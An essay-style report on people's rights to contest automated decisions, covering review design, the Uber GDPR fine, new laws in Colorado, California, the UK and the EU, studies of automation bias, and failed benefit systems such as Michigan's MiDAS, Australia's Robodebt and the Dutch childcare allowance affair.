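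His proposed remedy is a right to question the system. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the same model. They could change details of their application up to 50 times and see the resulting scores, without seeing how the model works. In his example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

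This gives Maria much better evidence than an explanation the employer has chosen. It doesn't prove age discrimination, because a later graduation year might also suggest more recent training, but the employer is the right party to make that argument. Stewart's limits and thresholds are illustrative, and he has no results from people using such a system.

Huang and Grote also propose letting people ask several questions of their own. They warn that someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information, so the number of questions has to be limited. Many people won't know which questions to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of her habits matter to a doctor. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who understand both the model and the law, though they accept this would be expensive.

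An organisation could reduce the cost by running the most common tests itself and sending the results with the decision. Stewart estimates that 10 to 15 questions would cover the standard protected characteristics. They could not cover every combination, but Maria would find out that her graduation year affected the decision without having to suspect it first.

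## Building a review that can change the decision

Maria's evidence about her graduation year helps her only if somebody considers it and can change the result. The employer might pass her appeal to an assistant who compares the same score with the same cut-off and confirms the rejection, so that the software's decision stands despite the human review.

### What a reviewer needs

A man will lose his food assistance because the agency counted one job twice. On 10 June he phones to say that Hartley Foods and Hartley Foods Inc. are the same company. A reviewer who can see only the software's summary will find an income above the limit and conclude that the software was right. To find the mistake, she has to open the wage database and notice, for example, that both entries have the same employer tax number. She must also be allowed to accept evidence the software never had, such as his payslip.

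The reviewer needs the authority to change the result herself. If she can only recommend a correction to the team that runs the software, the person contesting the decision has no way to argue with the people who will decide. Office routines can also weaken her formal authority. If staff must write a page to reverse a decision but only tick a box to confirm it, and their manager counts the cases they close each hour, they will confirm too many decisions.

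Training should cover how the software fails as well as how to operate it. A reviewer who knows that the database sometimes lists one company under two names will look for duplicates.

At a minimum, the reviewer should not have made or approved the original decision, and reversing it should not count against her manager's targets. She also needs independent evidence, because even a reviewer in a separate office will repeat an error if she relies on the database entry that caused it.

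The review needs a deadline and a consequence if the agency misses it. If the man's payments have already stopped and the review is late, they should resume automatically until the agency finishes. American credit-card law uses a milder penalty, under which a bank that mishandles a billing dispute can lose up to $50 of the disputed amount, even if the charge was correct.

The reviewer should record what she examined, how she answered the affected person's objection and why she upheld or reversed the decision. That person can use the record in court, and an auditor can use it to check whether the reviewer examined the case or just signed off on it.

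The remedy has to undo all the effects of the mistake. Suppose his payments stop on 1 July and a late review ends in his favour in September. If the agency only resumes paying him $280 a month from September, he is still $560 short for July and August. The agency also has to correct the duplicate entry, or the software will reject him again at the next check.

### Four designs for a right to contest

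In 2021 the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that Americans should have an individual right to contest decisions made by AI, including decisions by private companies. American proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and impact assessments, which examine a whole system. These can prevent mistakes but don't help someone a mistake has already harmed, so Kaminski and Urban wanted a right to contest in addition to them.

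Rights to contest differ in two ways. First, a law can fix the steps in detail or set a broad standard and leave the steps to the decision-maker. Second, it can provide only a procedure or also give people a substantive right that the procedure protects. Existing law includes examples of all four combinations.

| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed rules** | American copyright takedowns | American credit-card disputes |
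| **Broad standard** | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | Europe's "right to be forgotten" |

Under the American takedown rules, a platform that wants protection from liability removes material when it receives a valid copyright complaint. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The platform never has to work out who is right, which keeps its costs down, but an uploader loses at least two weeks even if the complaint is nonsense.

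A credit-card customer has 60 days to dispute a billing error in writing. The law lists what counts as an error, and the bank must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. The dispute has suspensive effect because, until it is resolved, the customer can withhold the disputed amount and the bank may not report it as overdue.

The right to be forgotten lets people ask a search engine to remove results that appear when someone searches for their name. They have a real claim, but the search engine, a private company, designs the procedure and makes the first ruling by weighing their privacy against the public's interest in the information.

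The GDPR gives people a right to contest automated decisions, but it doesn't specify the steps of the review or the grounds on which a challenge should succeed. A company can therefore offer a web form that changes almost nothing and claim to have complied.

The credit-card design seems the best of the four for large numbers of decisions about money, because customers know what they have to show and the bank bears much of the cost of delay. It is harder to copy for hiring, where nobody can list every possible error in advance. Even there, a law could set the deadline and the reviewer's powers.

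### How Uber's software suspended drivers

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore treats human review before a decision differently from review afterwards. Its prohibition doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision, whereas a later review is only a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception already permits. The largest fine so far under the article depended on this difference.

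Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, according to the official summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If a driver's ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. The suspected frauds included detours to raise the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

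A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, collected complaints from 171 drivers and took them to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The case passed to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000.

The Dutch regulator found that no person had taken part in Uber's decisions to block drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated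 decisions.

Uber has appealed. The company said in a statement, published in La Nación's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal. The regulator agrees that the violations have stopped.

Uber also told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. It considers the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

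Some of this reply doesn't address the problem. A driver whom the software suspends on Friday loses the weekend's fares even if an employee restores the account on Monday. A right to appeal also doesn't change who made the original decision. The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason, and it excludes the temporary fraud suspensions that the regulator also counted. But the two sides disagree about whether software made the permanent deactivations, and the appeal will have to settle that.

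The amount of the fine may also change. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. It also cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

### When a human check is only symbolic

Involving an employee in the decision might not have been enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case brought by other drivers, whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had made the decisions. As BDK Advokati describes Uber's account, software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then took over.

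The team worked in Kraków and did not speak to the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber failed to show that the team's investigations were much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples of staff talking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* confirms that the court rejected the "human in the loop" defence.

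The judgment weakens Uber's reply to the 2026 fine because it shows that a court may not accept staff handling of a file as proof of human review. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers has to keep records of what they examined and what they changed.

The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) was meant to help organisations judge whether a person's part in a decision is meaningful. It uses "human intervention" both for taking part in the original decision and for reviewing it later. PPC Land reports that under the draft, assessors must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case warrants it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, under the final guidance, issued in July 2025, assessors should also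 consider all relevant factors, including ones the software did not use.

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. Its November 2025 proposal would turn the individual's right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also clarify that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. If the EU adopts the proposal, companies will find it easier to act first and offer a review later, so the quality of that review will matter more.

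### What happens first under newer laws

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that British companies can now justify automated decisions by their "legitimate interests", a ground that the EU does not accept for this purpose. In return, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires them to tell people about these decisions, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request.

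An organisation has one month to respond and can extend this by two more. The EU's GDPR sets the same limits. Neither law suspends the decision in the meantime, so a driver could lose three months' income before she gets an answer. If she disputes the accuracy of her data, the GDPR lets her demand that the company restrict its use of the data while it checks. But this doesn't clearly oblige the company to reopen her account.

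Colorado's new law describes the reviewer in more detail. Holland & Knight (2026) lists the requirements. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the primary evidence;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- have information about the software's inputs, its limitations and the main factors behind its output.

A reviewer who met all of these would probably find the man's duplicate job. But companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank could hardly claim that it can't afford to review a refused mortgage, while a company that screens thousands of applicants for low-paid jobs might well say that about each rejection. That kind of company is also the most likely to have automated the decision.

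Enforcement is weak as well. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the court order in xAI's lawsuit pauses enforcement and also rules out later penalties for violations during the pause. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, as Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) explains. With the rules adopted only in November, the right to a review will probably be unenforceable when it begins in January 2027.

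The right arises only after an adverse decision, and the statute does not suspend that decision. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill describes a comment with two requests to the state, to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending and to make reviewers record what they considered. Thornhill says both would go beyond what the law requires. The state's own August 2026 proposal dealt with the reviewer's independence and power to override the software, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026).

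From January 2027, California's privacy rules will generally require companies that use software to make significant decisions, for example about jobs, housing or loans, to let people opt out. A company is exempt if it lets people appeal to a person who understands the software's output and has the power to change the decision. Unlike the opt-out, which prevents an automated decision, an appeal only corrects one that has already taken effect. Companies that expect few appeals will presumably prefer to offer appeals. A separate California bill, SB 947, would require a person to check the software's output before an employer acts on it to discipline or dismiss a worker.

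The EU's Platform Work Directive applies that principle to people who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if it can't.

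The directive also protects the staff who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including overriding it. Few laws address the risk that reversing a decision will hurt the reviewer's career. But a worker's request for a review does not suspend the decision, and unlike Seattle's ordinance, the directive doesn't require two weeks' notice before deactivation. An innocent driver may still be out of work until the platform replies.

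The EU's Digital Services Act covers decisions by online platforms to remove posts or close accounts. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by software alone. They can also go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to rule, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The post can stay down throughout. A three-month wait may not bother a shop owner who wants an old photo restored, but it makes the review effectively useless to a candidate whose post was removed a week before an election.

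| Law | Must a person decide before it takes effect? | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Human intervention, with a month to respond, extendable by two |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Usually not | Human intervention, with the same time limits |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Human review, if commercially reasonable |
| California privacy rules | No, if the company offers a human appeal | Appeal to someone who can change the result |
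| Platform Work Directive | Yes, to restrict, suspend or end an account | Reply within two weeks |
| Digital Services Act | No | Complaint to the platform, then an outside body |

None of these laws generally suspends a decision when someone challenges it. They also tend to give reviewers either independence or authority, but not both. Colorado's reviewer can overturn a decision, but the company chooses the reviewer. The outside dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act are independent of the platforms, but their rulings are not binding. An outside reviewer whose ruling takes effect unless the company goes to court would have both independence and authority, although the company would pay more for each dispute.

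### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

All these laws rest on the assumption that a person who looks at a decision will notice if it is wrong. Ben Green challenged that assumption in 2022, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight such policies require. In his view, human oversight can make a bad system look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto frontline staff. He wanted agencies to show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the software.

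Later experiments support much of his worry. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates from sets of résumés, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled the résumés for quality and signalled race through names and affiliations. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. A reviewer who followed recommendations this closely would give Maria very little protection against a model that penalised her age.

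Reviewers may also accept more errors when correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, another 2025 study, Jacob Beck and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Some had to supply the right answer whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An agency should therefore make confirming a decision at least as much work as reversing it. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it.

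Training doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six medical cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had already taken a course on using AI. One group received sound advice on all six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. The trial was small, but the participants were experts in the subject and knew that AI makes mistakes.

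The people in these experiments were making a first decision with a computer's advice, and nobody had complained. A reviewer hearing a challenge has the objection to direct her to a possible mistake. Once the man has told her that the two Hartleys are one company, she doesn't have to discover it herself. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on human involvement in the original decision than against human intervention after a challenge. They also give agencies another reason to tell people enough to make a specific objection.

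People judge automated scores better when they have information of their own. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for some time a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had something to compare the score with.

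Automation may not be the main reason reviewers defer to a first decision. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. If people defer to any earlier opinion, a human official's signature on the first decision could mislead a reviewer as much as an algorithm's score.

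A simple precaution is to have the reviewer read the evidence and the objection and write down a provisional answer before she sees the original decision. If the two differ, she looks for the reason. This takes longer than checking a decision already on the screen, so agencies might reserve it for the most serious cases.

### Letting software do the second review

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they sometimes reverse decisions that were right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone offers some support for this. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was more accurate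 than the person, adding the person tended to make the results worse.

Software could also spare people a long wait, since a program could find the man's duplicate job in seconds and search every other file for the same fault. Someone with a month's rent at stake might prefer a correct answer today to waiting until September for a sympathetic official.

But a second system is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first system wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 people, and the second is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, the second will miss about 10 of the 100 wrongful rejections. If it shares half of the first system's mistakes, because both use the same wage data or learned from similar examples, it will miss 50.

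Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Buying the second system from another supplier is therefore a weak guarantee of independence. Giving it different evidence, such as payslips instead of the wage database, should help more.

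A program that applies the agency's rules will also uphold a decision that correctly follows an unlawful rule, as in the Californian health coverage case. Some people also want to explain themselves to someone who can be held responsible for the answer, which was Mashaw's point about dignity.

A good compromise is to let software grant challenges but not refuse them. If 1,000 people object and the second system finds a clear mistake in 300 files, the agency can correct those the same day and leave the other 700 to its reviewers. This works better for decisions that cost little to undo, such as granting one month of food assistance, than for releasing money that may belong to a fraud victim.

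It also creates a new risk, because reviewers will soon realise that they only see objections the software did not grant, and may start to assume that these are weak. The agency could reduce this risk by also sending them some objections the software would have granted, without marking which ones. The people who filed those objections would wait longer than necessary, so their payments should continue in the meantime.

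## Benefit systems where the safeguards failed

Over the past two decades, governments in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands have wrongly cut off hundreds of thousands of people's benefits or demanded repayment from them. Nearly all of these people had a formal right to appeal, but many never reached a hearing. In Australia, the government kept using an unlawful method for more than two years after tribunal members began rejecting it. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits have since reconstructed what happened.

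### Michigan treats silence as fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It compared the earnings reported by claimants with those reported by employers. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, the software spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over every week of the quarter, so somebody who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have hidden a job.

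The claimants said that the agency then sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. They had ten days to answer. The agency often sent it to an online account they had stopped checking once they found work, and if they didn't reply, the system recorded fraud. They then had thirty days to appeal before the decision became final.

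The agency collected these debts by taking people's wages and tax refunds. Government Technology reports that Michigan's fraud penalty, at four times the disputed amount, was the highest in the country. A person accused of wrongly obtaining $3,000 would owe $15,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest.

Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state rechecked some of them and found that 93% of those findings were wrong. It started with the cases that the computer had decided alone, which numbered more than 20,000 according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had taken some part.

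The 93% is therefore an early figure for one group of cases. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the completed review found errors in 85% of the fully automated findings and 44% of those with some staff involvement. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. Even 44% is a dreadful error rate for accusations of fraud. These percentages concern only fraud, and some of the people the state cleared may still have received too much money through an honest mistake.

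The hearings seem to have worked. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud finding. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the state unemployment agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

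The agency sometimes collected money even after people objected. In December 2014, Grant Bauserman, who later led a class action, protested against a demand for nearly $20,000. The agency took his tax refunds the following June and cancelled the fraud finding in September.

Giving people twenty days instead of ten would have done little for those who never opened the questionnaire. A mailed letter showing the wages the agency had assigned to each week would have helped much more, because people could have seen that those assignments were wrong. A rule that a protest stops collection would have protected Bauserman. The most useful change would have been requiring the agency to produce evidence of intent before finding fraud, since a person's failure to respond is not evidence that she lied.

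A short wait would also have been worthwhile if it had stopped just 2.3% of the errors. This figure comes from the earlier formula, assuming that 93% of decisions are wrong and keeping the other figures from the ten-day example.

In August 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings without staff involvement. Government Technology found that officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year earlier. The state refunded about $21 million. Some of the accused had gone bankrupt by 2022, when the state agreed to pay another $20 million after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue it for damages.

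### Robodebt and the tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging. It began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Software compared the income people reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the software divided the annual figure evenly over the year.

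Suppose a student has no wages and claims benefits for the first half of the year, then works for the second half and claims nothing.

| Half of the year | Claimed benefits? | Real wages per fortnight | Wages after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Second | No | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. But averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, so the agency demands money back. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed earnings were stable all year. This was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

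The letters generally gave people 21 days to confirm or correct their income online. In practice, they had to find payslips or bank statements that were sometimes more than five years old. Staff could previously get wage records from employers, but the agency now left most of this work to the person it suspected of owing money. The early letters did not give the scheme's helpline number. If people could not prove their real fortnightly income, the agency could take the averaged debt from their benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

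By late 2016 the agency was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism by the end of that year. But the government continued the scheme until November 2019.

People could ask the agency to review a debt and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017, some people won these appeals. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-level decisions that rejected averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government could accept a loss, recalculate that debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the next level,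 where a published ruling would have been harder to ignore.

Court cases nearly failed for a similar reason. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left her with little to sue about. It also recalculated Deanna Amato's debt properly, reducing it from more than A$2,700 to A$1.48. But it had already taken her tax refund, so her case could go ahead. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that her original debt was unlawful.

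The judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government refunded that money and paid A$112 million more. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in 2023 that averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

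A longer deadline would have helped people who could still get their payslips. A better letter would have helped more, since the student in the example could have spotted the false wages if the letter had listed them by fortnight. If every dispute had automatically stopped collection, Amato could have kept her refund. But many others paid without objecting because they trusted the government's figures or were afraid, and that rule would not have helped them.

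The safeguards needed a rule requiring an agency that loses on a general legal point to either appeal promptly or apply the ruling to everyone. With that rule, the 2017 tribunal decisions could have ended income averaging more than two years earlier.

### The Dutch courts uphold the recoveries

Dutch parents had better access to judges whose rulings counted. They could object to the tax authority, then sue in a district court and appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, but for years its rulings made things worse.

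The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and works out the exact amount after the year ends. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority demanded the whole year's allowance back. A mother who received €10,000 towards a €12,000 bill, but had proof of only €1,800 of her €2,000 share, would have had to repay all €10,000.

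The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to inspect, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores. A person therefore took part in the decision but had no way to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

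In 2014 the authority stopped paying families who used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud. The National Ombudsman examined 232 of these cases in 2017 and found that the authority had stopped the payments before establishing that the parents had done anything wrong. The authority asked parents for evidence without making clear what was missing, and some waited more than a year for an answer to their objections. In the wider affair, it also refused many parents an affordable repayment plan because it had classed them as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

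The Council of State interpreted the law as ruling out a partial allowance, and lower courts generally followed it. A parent could therefore go before an independent judge, prove that she had paid nearly all she owed, and still lose the whole allowance. The Council changed its position in October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published the next year, criticised the courts as well as ministers, parliament and the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. The authorities have since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

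If the authority had listed the missing documents, many parents could have supplied them. Suspending every disputed recovery would have let families keep money they needed while they waited. But continuing benefits during a challenge helps much less when the reviewer applies the same bad rule. Continuing the monthly payments could even have backfired while the Council held to its strict reading, because a family that received €800 a month during a two-year dispute and then lost would have owed another €19,200.

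### Half a million Medicaid renewals

In the United States, an error in Medicaid renewals ended much faster. States had kept most people enrolled during the pandemic and began checking everyone's eligibility again in 2023. Federal rules required them to check the data they already had first. If the data showed that a person still qualified, the state had to renew her coverage without asking her for anything.

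Many states' systems ran this check on the whole family. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023) points out that the regulation plainly requires a decision about each individual. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* describes a federal letter of 30 August 2023 that warned all fifty states about the mistake.

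Children usually qualify for insurance at higher incomes than their parents do. A mother may now earn too much for her own coverage but not for her son's. The state already has enough information to renew him, but the system can't renew the whole family, so it sends her a form. She generally has at least thirty days to return it. She may reasonably see no point in doing so, since she knows she no longer qualifies. If she doesn't reply, her son loses his insurance too.

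The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, required affected states to pause these terminations and restore people's coverage. Within about three weeks of the letter, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had admitted the problem. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their insurance back. Repairing the software was slower. According to America's Essential Hospitals, a CMS official expected it to take some states several months.

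CMS identified an error that affected half a million people, stopped the states from acting on it and made them find those affected, so people did not have to appeal individually. An ordinary hearing would have been a poor way to find the error, because the letters told families, correctly, that they had not returned a form. If states had sent a separate result for each family member, with the data behind it, a caseworker or parent could have noticed that the boy already qualified.

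However, the remedy relied on states to report their own mistakes. *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2023) reports that Texas and Florida both assured CMS that they were checking people individually. Texas was barely renewing anyone automatically and had already ended coverage for 500,000 to 750,000 children. Georgetown also cites a federal projection that 74% of children who lost coverage would still be eligible, so the family-level error was only part of a larger problem with paperwork. When CBS News asked whether reinstated people might lose their insurance again, CMS declined to speculate.

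A longer wait would have helped some families by giving a mother, for example, more chances to learn that the form also concerned her son. But the state would still have been asking for information it already had. The simplest protection would have been to bar the state from ending anyone's coverage until it had completed a separate check for that person.

### Australian jobseekers and a missing choice

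Australia has had another failure since Robodebt. Unemployed people there must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and going to appointments. Private companies, called providers, set most of these tasks. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has recorded a demerit when a provider decides that somebody missed a task without a valid reason.

After five demerits, the benefits agency, Services Australia, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it decides that she can, she enters the "Penalty Zone". There, she loses one week's payment the first time she fails to meet a requirement without a reasonable excuse, and two weeks' payment the second time. The third time, the agency cancels her payment. She gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

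In April 2022 Parliament changed the law so that officials "may" impose these penalties, rather than "must". An official now had to decide whether cancelling the payment was appropriate, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. It might not be, for example, if she missed a morning appointment but came that afternoon.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that when an official rejected a person's excuse and recorded the failure, the system automatically cancelled that person's payment. An official had considered each case but had answered only the first of the two questions required by law. Nobody had changed the software to match the new law. The responsible department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers understood the software, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the new law.

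The department unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people, before it paused these decisions on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46% of the people affected were First Nations, compared with about 16% of those using the employment service. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness.

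People whose benefits were cancelled could challenge the decision before a tribunal, but the standard letter gave no reason except that the person had no reasonable excuse, and it mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. The letter stated that it was a notice of a decision under social security law, but did not explain that this meant the person could go to the tribunal. In one of four recorded interviews that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the official never mentioned a review. People could not appeal against the five demerits or the capability assessment that had put them in the Penalty Zone. Because a cancellation cost four weeks' money, many could expect to be back on benefits before any tribunal ruled.

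A letter with proper reasons might have exposed the mistake. An official who had to explain why cancellation was appropriate for this particular person would have had nothing to write, because nobody had considered the question.

The evidence for a short wait is also unusually good here. People outside the Penalty Zone have five business days to explain a missed task before their payment stops, but in the Penalty Zone the system stops it at once. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the person. Common reasons were illness and confusion over the date, time or place. Many of these people could probably have kept their payments if somebody had spoken to them first. The Ombudsman wants the five-day period to apply in the Penalty Zone as well.

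A delay would not have given officials the missing choice, though. Even if an official had taken five more days, the software would still have cancelled the payment as soon as the official rejected the excuse.

### Paying people back, and starting again

The department announced the pause almost eight months after it began, and first wrote to the people affected in June 2025. In February 2025, the agency was still threatening people by letter with cancellations it had stopped carrying out.

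By December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,964 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445, or roughly four weeks of benefits. The government refused compensation to people whose payments it believed it would have lawfully cancelled anyway, unless they could supply more information. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim.

Compensation is meant to cover a loss, so there is an argument for denying it to people who would have lost the payment anyway. But this requires the department to guess what an official would have decided if one had exercised discretion, partly from providers' records that the Ombudsman found thin. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair and objected to making people find evidence from three years earlier to correct the government's own error.

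A second fault probably affected far more people. When the system stops someone's payment, they have four weeks from being notified to reconnect with their provider or explain themselves. The system used the wrong dates to calculate those four weeks, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations page *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. The department caused the fault in December 2020 when it introduced the five-day grace period, and staff noticed it in September 2024.

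An analysis that the Guardian reported in 2025 put the number of unlawful cancellations above 300,000. Some of the people affected may not have lost money they needed. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) says the department plans to consider whether a claimant had already found a job or was receiving another benefit.

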